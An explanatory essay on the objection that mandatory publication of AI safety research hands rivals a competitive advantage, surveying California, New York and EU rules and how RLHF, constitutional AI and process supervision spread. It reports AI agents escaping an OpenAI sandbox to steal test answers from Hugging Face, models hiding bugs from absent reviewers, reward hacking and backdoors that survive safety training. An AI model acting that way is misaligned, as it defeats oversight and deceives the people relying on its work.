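# The competitive disadvantage objection to mandatory publication of AI safety research

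## What would a duty to publish safety research add to what labs already disclose?

Mandatory publication of AI safety research is a proposed legal duty for the companies that build the most capable AI models. They would have to publish what their researchers learn about how AI models can cause harm and how to detect or prevent it. Companies already publish some of this work, but each decides what to release and when. One objection to the duty is that competitors read what a company publishes, so a company that studies and discloses a lot may end up funding its rivals' progress. The strength of this objection depends partly on how far the duty would go beyond existing law, because disclosures the law already requires cannot count as a new disadvantage.

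The argument for mandatory publication begins with the fact that AI companies know more about their systems than outsiders do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and argued that transparency begins with requiring companies to publish information about their systems. Such a requirement could cover a developer's whole research output or only a few pages of test results, and the legislators who drew on the report chose something much closer to the latter.

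### What the duty could cover

Frontier developers, which people in the field usually call labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Safety research studies how AI models can cause harm and how to detect or prevent it, and includes methods, test results and reports of failures. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. A recipe for training a model can qualify.

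A publication duty could apply to methods, to findings about particular models, or to reports of incidents. Methods are ways of training, filtering or monitoring a model so that it does less harm, and other developers can often apply them to their own models. Findings concern one model, for example that it gives a novice real help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, or that it behaves better when it detects a test. Incident reports describe events in which a model did damage or escaped its developer's control. Existing law covers incidents and, in summary form, findings, but it leaves developers almost entirely free to decide whether to publish methods.

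### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

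A large frontier developer must publish two documents. The first is a framework describing how the company approaches ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The second is a transparency report, due whenever the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A smaller frontier developer must also issue a transparency report, but only with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A system card, the document developers publish with a model to report its tests, risks and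 safeguards, can serve as the transparency report if it contains the same information.

This duty is limited mostly by the term "catastrophic risk". The statute reserves it for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. A study of how a chatbot affects depressed users falls outside the duty, even if its results are alarming. The legislature also wasn't seeking much new information. It found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and it gave inconsistent and insufficient reporting as the reason for a mandate.

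Developers report other information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large frontier developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public instead gets an anonymised, aggregated annual digest, starting in 2027.

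Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with the Californian statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets the same thresholds for computation and revenue and requires the same two published documents, though the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail". The confidential reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. Large developers that fail to publish a required document face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3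 million for each later one.

The incident rules are narrower than their name suggests. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased, inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, bodily injury or damage on a very large scale. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates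 a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena mainly doubt that the breach demonstrated such an increase. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer must give little more than a date, a short plain statement and the reasons it qualifies. OpenAI published its summary of the breach voluntarily.

Neither state requires developers to publish research as such. Both legislatures touched on the subject once, in nearly identical findings that companies "conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts" and that public trust would benefit from more information about what frontier models can do. Findings explain why a legislature acted but create no obligations. The binding sections require a developer to describe how it manages risk and to summarize what it concluded about a model it is releasing, but not to publish the experiments behind either. Developers may also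 redact trade secrets from what they publish.

The New York State Senate's text authorises the new office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would help safety and transparency. A regulator could try to use those words to create a duty to publish research without going back to the legislature. But the examples in the same clause (information after incidents, plans for sharing, delivery of frameworks to the office) are much more modest, and a developer would surely contest a rule that went so far beyond them.

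### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the obligations, and a company that does not sign it must still comply with the Act by some other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

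Officials receive far more under the Code than under either American statute. The safety chapter, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, commits each signatory to give the AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules, a full report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report must contain:

- all results of tests that bear on the model's systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored them;
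- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- every safety measure in place, and the known limitations of each;
- a high-level description of the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months.

The report must also cover such things as new architectures that make models markedly more capable or cheaper to run, if they bear on systemic risk. Competitors would be eager to see much of this. Labs must also report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. These incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Hugging Face case is much closer to that category than to anything in the American definitions.

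The public receives a fraction of this. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and after removing sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. On research, the Code contains only a non-binding introductory recital in which signatories recognise the advantages of sharing methods for testing models. The European rules therefore cover some methods, since a signatory must describe to the AI Office the safeguards it has built into a product, but they do not require it to tell anyone else how those safeguards work.

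The main duties in all three sets of rules apply when a model is about to reach customers, but research often involves no such model. A team may study a training technique, a type of failure or a way of catching deception across several experimental models that the company never sells, so no release triggers a report.

### Proposals in Congress and from Anthropic

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had made three substantial proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would test advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced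 model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

These are mainly powers to inspect and to forbid. They would let the government learn more, perhaps much more, about frontier models without necessarily revealing anything to the public or competitors. The clearest precedent for publication is the first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, which included model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The cards and frameworks closely resemble what California already requires. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, that a separate Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements on certain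 AI companies.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for legislation that names five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work within a company with access close to an employee's), speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The five principles do not include publishing research, but the essay discusses it as part of Anthropic's own strategy. Amodei writes that other companies could adopt technical safety innovations once someone has published them, and counts this among the ways one careful company can reduce risk across the industry. This is an argument for voluntary publication. A legal duty would also cover companies that have not chosen to publish, and results that even a willing company might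 prefer to keep private.

### A study that today's rules leave in the drawer

Suppose, for example, a frontier developer wants to know whether its coding models report their own mistakes. Its safety team trains three small experimental models, which no customer will use, and plants known bugs in the programs they work on. The models report 70 per cent of the bugs when they expect a human reviewer and 30 per cent when they do not. After some months the team traces the gap to the last stage of training, which rewards finished work and so teaches models not to mention doubts. The researchers change the reward, and the gap nearly closes. The retrained models also complete more programming tasks, because they now repair errors they previously left unreported. The team writes this up in 40 pages, with code, and stores the report on an internal server.

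Under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the company would not have to publish the study. It has released no new model, so no transparency report is due. There has been no critical safety incident, because nobody was harmed and the models misbehaved in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. If the company came to think that its commercial model had the same flaw, and that the flaw might help a model evade control, it might include a sentence or two in its next summary of risk assessments. Both laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this does not oblige the company to release the study. In Europe, the company might describe the new reward to the AI Office once it used the reward as a safeguard in a product, but the published summary would contain a high-level description at most.

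A duty to publish research would require the developer to release the 40 pages, with the test, the explanation, the corrected reward and, depending on how the legislature drafted the rule, the code. Every other developer that trains its models in a similar way would learn that those models may be hiding errors too, and could check for this and have a remedy to try. It would also learn from the paper how to build a better coding assistant.

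## What exactly is the objection, and do labs act on it?

The competitive disadvantage objection starts from cases like the coding study, where rivals would get a repair that one company had paid for. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. Safety research contains things that rivals can use, such as methods, code and knowledge of what fails.
2. Publication gives these things away, and the publisher cannot take them back.
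3. Frontier developers compete so closely that even a few months' lead is worth a great deal.
4. A duty to publish therefore costs most to the developer that does the most safety research and reports it most fully, and costs nothing to a developer that does none.

Much safety research has commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to make models follow human wishes and ended up making chatbots commercially viable. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, gives the example of methods that prevent "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by cheating at a task. One commenter objected that business customers care only about everyday failures. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, whichever supplier they had chosen, the commenter argued, so customers have little reason to pay one supplier extra for making it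 less likely. The essay's author replied that the two kinds of failure overlap, because a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and is also a warning of worse failures. The commenter agreed. On this reasoning, the objection applies mainly to research that makes a product more reliable, and much less to research whose only benefit is a lower chance of disaster.

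Rivals still need staff and computing power to apply what they read, and they might have learned it anyway. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", although the author doubts that they reach China this way. A lab that publishes therefore loses its remaining head start. Suppose the corrected reward in the coding study is worth $2 million a month to the lab that invented it while nobody else has it, and rivals would find it themselves in ten months. If rivals can apply it at once, publishing immediately costs the lab $20 million, publishing after six months costs $8 million, and publishing after ten months costs nothing.

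How much a head start matters depends on how close the race is, and the companies' safety policies suggest they think it is very close. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic now commits to delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies would be unlikely to make their safety commitments depend on their rivals if they thought leads were unimportant, though they have an obvious interest in describing their market as a close race.

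The burden would also be very uneven. The Future of Life Institute counted publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks from January 2023 to May 2026. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The first three companies produced about 90 per cent of the total. If unpublished research is distributed in a similar way, nearly all the research released under a duty to publish would come from those three, and all nine could use it.

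### Three different losses

People who make the objection often conflate three kinds of harm to the publisher. The first is relative loss, which means that rivals may catch up. In the coding example, they can do so by copying the corrected reward. The second is lost return, which means that the publisher may earn less on its research spending, in this case the months of salaries and computing that produced the corrected reward. The third is exposure, which means that the public may blame the publisher for a problem that other companies' models share. For example, a headline might announce that this company's AI hides its bugs without mentioning that every other company's AI does too.

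A company can suffer lost return without relative loss, and vice versa. Imagine two equally matched labs that each spend $10 million on a different safety study. While a study is private, customers will pay its owner $15 million extra for the improved product. Once both labs' products have the improvement, competition cuts the premium to $6 million for each lab. If both labs publish, neither suffers a relative loss because neither falls behind. But each earns $12 million from the two improvements, for a profit of $2 million instead of the $5 million it would have made if both studies had stayed private. A lab would make even more, $6 million, by canceling its own study and using the other lab's published one. Economists call this a collective-action problem because both labs gain if both do the research, but each gains more by leaving it to the other.

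Each problem needs a different remedy. A lawmaker can limit relative loss by making rivals publish too, by allowing a delay, or by letting the company remove the passages that rivals could use most easily. Making rivals publish does not fix lost return, as the two labs show. Fixing it takes money, or a duty to do research as well as publish it. The closed-door essay suggests tax breaks for companies whose published work demonstrably improves results on independent safety tests. To address exposure, an outside body could run the same test on every company's model and publish the results side by side, so that readers could see whether a flaw was one company's or the whole industry's. Delay would only postpone the bad publicity, and cutting the method out of a paper would leave the embarrassing result in.

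### What the labs have done

If managers at the labs believe the objection, they are likely to hold back methods that improve products, publish more freely where rivals have little to gain, and become stricter as competition grows. Their conduct is evidence of what they believe, but they may misjudge how much publication would hurt their lab, since a manager who blocks a paper faces few consequences for being overcautious.

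In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Yet the same document included a long system card about the model's risks, which contained at least some unflattering findings.

The clearest change of policy came at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered "strategic". Researchers also had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers blocked some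 papers altogether, including ones that contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or in which Gemini compared badly with competitors. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that the policy had changed.

Google has more reason than most to believe the objection. In 2017 its researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out that Google was late to profit from it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* cites a Financial Times report in which a current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

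The six-month embargo makes sense only if managers think that much of a paper's competitive value disappears within half a year. That supports the claim that short leads matter, but it also suggests that a delay could protect most of the value. However, the restrictions covered generative AI in general, and it is unclear how many safety papers they affected. Some of the restrictions also don't fit the objection. Sherwood News reports that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and according to ITdaily, it did so to avoid appearing hostile. A company concerned only with its position against OpenAI would have wanted to publish that work.

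Meta has moved in the same direction. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that the company had added a further review before its Fundamental AI Research lab could publish, and was pushing the lab to work more on products and less on sharing research, which can help competitors. The change bothered Yann LeCun, the lab's co-founder, so much that he told colleagues he might resign as its chief scientist. Heise online's *FAIR* reports that a Meta spokesperson replied, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without making its design or code public. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes this as a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy, but the decision concerned a product and is weak evidence of how Meta treats safety research.

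Accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes appear to conflict. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that most of its work relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, is published, but allowed that colleagues might face more pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, while Gao was describing a much smaller body of research.

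A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. A company worried about relative loss should hesitate more over papers that offer solutions, because rivals can copy a solution but gain little beyond a warning from an unsolved problem. A company worried about exposure would behave as the researcher described.

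Anthropic's staff describe the most open policy of the four. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the essay's author that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though not always. Another researcher said in 2025 that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Amodei's argument that published safety methods can raise standards across the industry fits this account, but all of this evidence comes from people who work at Anthropic.

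### Has publication fallen?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have announced any change to their publication policies in 2026. But Reuters reported in October that both had sought control over what outside evaluators publish, citing trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The Future of Life Institute's yearly figures give a rough check on whether the labs now say less publicly about their own safety research.

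| Publications on technical safety research | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

There is no general retreat from publishing in these counts. DeepMind's output fell for two years, which fits the reports of stricter review, but in the first five months of 2026 it published almost as much as in all of 2025. The numbers are small, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 before the institute's own team extended it, so different judgments about what to include could explain some of the change.

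Another count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), used a language model to sort the titles of 86 Anthropic blog posts, 59 OpenAI blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The share about safety fell steadily at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Anthropic's decline more likely reflects an increase in product announcements, a possibility the author also raises, because the number of its safety publications in the institute's list rose over the same period. DeepMind's share rose slightly, even though safety researchers there had told the author that permission to publish was harder to get.

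### Other reasons for silence

The closed-door essay attributes most unpublished safety work to ordinary causes such as lack of time and results that seem too incremental for a paper. That is plausible for a lab that ships new models every few months, and it matches what the Anthropic researchers described. But lack of time cannot explain an embargo on a finished paper.

Safety concerns are harder to separate from competitive ones. Some safety research is dual-use, meaning that it also makes models more capable or more useful as products, and a lab may sincerely fear speeding up the whole field. It may also fear that details of a weak safeguard will help attackers. Either fear can justify withholding a paper that the lab also has commercial reasons to keep from rivals, and OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it withheld details of GPT-4. One test of a lab's motive is whether it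 would show the paper in confidence to a rival's safety team. A lab afraid of attackers should be willing to do so, unlike one afraid of losing ground to rivals. The test fails for a lab that fears speeding up the whole field, because it would refuse too.

Fear of bad publicity fits several of the accounts better than fear of being copied. It explains the blocked comparisons that made Gemini look weak, and the trouble at OpenAI over problems without solutions. The essay adds that a lab might hide a safety method that works but costs too much to use, because critics would ask why the lab wasn't using it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind is also in a dispute with employees in London over what they may say in public. The dispute concerns contract clauses that ban criticism of the company for life. Google says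 it does not apply them to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Such clauses would protect a company's reputation even if it had no competitors. Bad publicity becomes a competitive disadvantage only when rivals have the same flaw and keep quiet about it.

The testimony comes from about twenty people, many anonymous and several former employees. People who left unhappy may be more willing to talk to journalists, while current employees have reasons to speak well of their employer. The essay's author is confident that labs keep some safety research to themselves but much less confident about why. Nobody outside the companies knows how many safety studies they complete, so outsiders can't tell what share is published. Anthropic's 20 publications in 2025, for example, could be most of its safety research for that year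 or a tenth of it.

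## Which safety methods could a rival turn into a better product?

Outsiders can't inspect the studies that labs keep private, but they can trace who used the published ones. Labs published reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI and process supervision as safety research, and all three methods later improved products. The papers on human feedback showed rivals how to use the method. Constitutional AI also showed them how to avoid much of the expensive human labelling. Process supervision came with a finished dataset, which made it the most generous release, but it probably wasn't the one that helped competitors most.

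### From backflips to chatbots

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, so somebody has to specify how to calculate the reward. Nobody knows how to do this for a task like cleaning a table, and a system that pursues a poor approximation may do things its designers never wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave this danger as a reason for their work. The team came from both OpenAI and DeepMind. Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), repeats three steps:

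1. The system attempts the task, and a person compares pairs of short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which clip the person will pick.
3. The system trains to raise the score it gets from the reward model, and its new attempts supply the next clips.

The reward model gives each clip a score. If two clips score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Scores of 2 and 1 give 73 per cent, and equal scores give 50 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, although a formula for a good backflip would have been hard to write.

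OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for the model to imitate, and then to rank the model's own answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. The two main training runs for the large version took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3. A competitor reading the paper would have learned that a final stage of training, using relatively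 little computation, could please customers more than a model a hundred times larger.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and RLHF became a standard part of building chatbots. Other companies did not have to work out the method themselves, because OpenAI had already published it.

### Did the method make the difference?

In 2023 Paul Christiano defended his early work on RLHF against people who thought it had hastened dangerous AI. The discussion, *thoughts on the impact of rlhf research*, is the fullest public argument about how much commercial value a safety method created. Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contributions to be a small part of total progress,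 since there are few such researchers and they aren't trying to speed things up.

One critic answered that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as roughly $10 billion of extra investment. Defenders credited the free and convenient chat window. The two sides also disagreed about two OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and the other by RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, but a commenter who had tested the older model found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the comparison is weak evidence. The InstructGPT experiment is better evidence, and it supports the critics. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the RLHF model about 73 per cent of the time over one that had only imitated examples, though such a preference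 doesn't necessarily win customers.

The two sides ended up closer than they began. The critic put total investment in AI at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. The other side guessed in reply that very advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

That dispute was about the speed of the whole field, whereas the competitive disadvantage objection is about which labs gain on their rivals. The critic's more relevant point was that before ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from the same circle. This was slightly too strong, because a DeepMind team had trained a dialogue model with human feedback in 2022. But OpenAI still reached the mass market first, even though the original method, which DeepMind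 researchers had co-written, had been public for five years and the InstructGPT recipe for more than eight months. Most competitors seem to have acted when they saw the product succeed, and the papers then made it easier for them to follow. Publication therefore did OpenAI little harm while nobody knew what the method was worth, but a law that forced out the recipe the week after ChatGPT's launch would have done much more.

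### Constitutional AI

Competitors who wanted to use the method in the InstructGPT paper still had to collect tens of thousands of human judgements of their own, which was expensive. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, showed how to do without many of these judgements by having a model apply about ten principles written in ordinary English.

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developer then instructs the model to criticise its answer using a principle, and the model writes that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy. It then rewrites the answer as a refusal with an explanation. The developer collects many such rewritten answers and trains the model on them. In a second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle,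 and the developer trains a reward model on these choices just as it would on human ones. People still judge helpfulness, but the AI makes all the judgements about harm.

The safety case for Constitutional AI was that humans will need AI help to supervise AI systems that outperform them. The method is also commercially useful because a company can change its model's behaviour by editing a sentence in the written principles and rerunning the process, where it once would have had to commission more human labels. Anthropic also released its principles and example prompts, so a competitor did not have to invent them.

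DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI is the published case that best fits the objection. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the Chinese developer used "the constitutional AI approach". It reports better performance in subjective evaluations, which judge the quality of open-ended answers, and does not present this as a gain in harmlessness. An American lab's safety paper thus helped a foreign competitor make its product more appealing.

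DeepSeek's report doesn't isolate how much constitutional AI contributed to the model, which came out two years after Anthropic's paper. Constitutional AI was one ingredient among many. DeepSeek also used an efficient network design and 1.5 million training examples, with the reasoning examples drawn from another of its own models.

Later uses are further from the original purpose. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) describes training a medical reasoning model with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, as the judge. Kimi scores each argument for specific evidence, logical progression, support for the answer and completeness. As in Anthropic's method, an AI judge gives feedback based on written criteria, but these criteria have nothing to do with harmful requests.

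Even a document about values can become a training tool. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used one of those models to convert the constitution into 329 separately scored items, then combined them into a reward with adjustable weights. A competitor could do the same, keep the items that customers like, and set the other weights to zero.

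### Process supervision

A developer can train a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it for the right final answer (outcome supervision) or for each correct step (process supervision). Outcome supervision sometimes rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) argued that process supervision is safer because it trains models to reason in ways that people have endorsed, and because people can follow the resulting reasoning more easily.

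A team at OpenAI asked people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a reward model to predict the marks. For a new problem, a language model wrote many solutions, and the system chose the one that the reward model rated most likely to be correct at every step. This method solved 78.2 per cent of a set of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent when the reward model was trained only on final answers.

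OpenAI then released about 800,000 of the step-by-step labels, hoping to encourage related safety research. This gave competitors both the method and the costly data, at least for mathematics. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source project on reasoning, trained a reward model on these labels and others.

Yet this does not seem to have given any rival a decisive advantage. For mathematics problems with a definite result, DeepSeek's report describes a reward that checks the final answer, the approach that had performed worse in OpenAI's experiment. DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless solved 90.2 per cent of MATH-500, which contains the same 500 problems, with a single attempt at each, while the OpenAI system had chosen from up to 1,860 attempts per problem. Other advances had overtaken the head start within 19 months.

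Process supervision still proved useful in other fields, but by then developers needed OpenAI's labels less. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies the method to systems that search for documents before answering, and an AI model writes the labels. Researchers agreed with 84 per cent of the labels in a sample of 50 solutions. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the method to writing software tests. Researchers checked 450 automatic labels by hand and corrected 46. A private collection of human labels that looked like a lasting advantage in 2023 would be worth much less in 2026.

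### Borrowing between American and Chinese developers

DeepSeek used constitutional AI in 2024. There is plenty of evidence that researchers borrowed safety methods across the Pacific in 2025 and 2026, but hardly any evidence that a lab did.

One example is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024. A reasoning model receives written safety rules and works through them before it answers. The developer then trains a model on these reasoning traces without showing it the rules, and finishes with reinforcement learning. Researchers soon built similar training sets, including SafeChain and STAR-1, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). According to *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), three groups built them to make DeepSeek's distilled models,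 which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, safer. An American company's paper thus improved a Chinese company's models, but researchers outside DeepSeek did the work, and DeepSeek may never have used it.

Ideas have also moved in the other direction. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) combines OpenAI's method with group relative policy optimization, an algorithm from DeepSeek. The model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average, which avoids the need for a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be. However, DeepSeek's algorithm is a general training algorithm, not a safety method.

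No American frontier developer appears to have said it adopted a Chinese lab's safety method. The Future of Life Institute found few safety publications from Chinese labs, so there was little to adopt. Companies that keep their training methods secret also seldom name the rivals they learn from, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that no method was adopted.

It can be hard to tell whether a company borrowed a rival's idea or developed it independently. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites posts on alignment midtraining by OpenAI, from March 2026, and Anthropic, from 5 May. Alignment midtraining teaches a model good behaviour between its initial training and its final tuning. If Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI, publication helped a rival within two months. But two months is a short time to start and finish a research project, so the companies were more likely working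 in parallel. In that case OpenAI's post helped Anthropic very little, because Anthropic had nearly finished its own work.

### Findings that improve no product

Much safety research demonstrates a failure without offering a fix. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, and found that the backdoor survived the usual kinds of safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that standard safety training is shallow, citing this result and another in which ten adversarial training examples undid a model's safeguards.

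A competitor that reads such work learns to distrust its own safety training and may spend money on further checks as a result. The work doesn't show it how to write better code or attract more users. Knowing which remedies fail might save it the modest cost of a few experiments. *Beyond Safe Data* responds to the findings with another safety method, which starts earlier in training.

Many papers contain both a warning and a method that others can copy. In the invented coding study, the warning is that models hide bugs from absent reviewers, and the method is a corrected reward, which also makes a better programming assistant. A law that sorted whole papers into "safety" and "capabilities" would misclassify this one under either label. A legislator who wanted to limit the harm to competition would have to consider each part of a paper separately and ask whether a reader could put it into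 a product.

### Estimating the loss

The estimate for the coding study multiplied the monthly value of exclusive use by the number of months rivals would need to find the method themselves, assuming they could apply the whole method at once. A paper may convey only part of what they need, so a fuller estimate also multiplies by the share it conveys. If exclusive use is worth $5 million a month, rivals would need six months to find the method, and the paper conveys half of what they need, the loss is $5 million × 6 × ½ = $15 million. These figures and all those in the table are illustrative.

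| Illustrative case | Monthly value | Months | Share conveyed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5 million | 6 | 50% | $15 million |
| Rivals nearly there | $5 million | 2 | 50% | $5 million |
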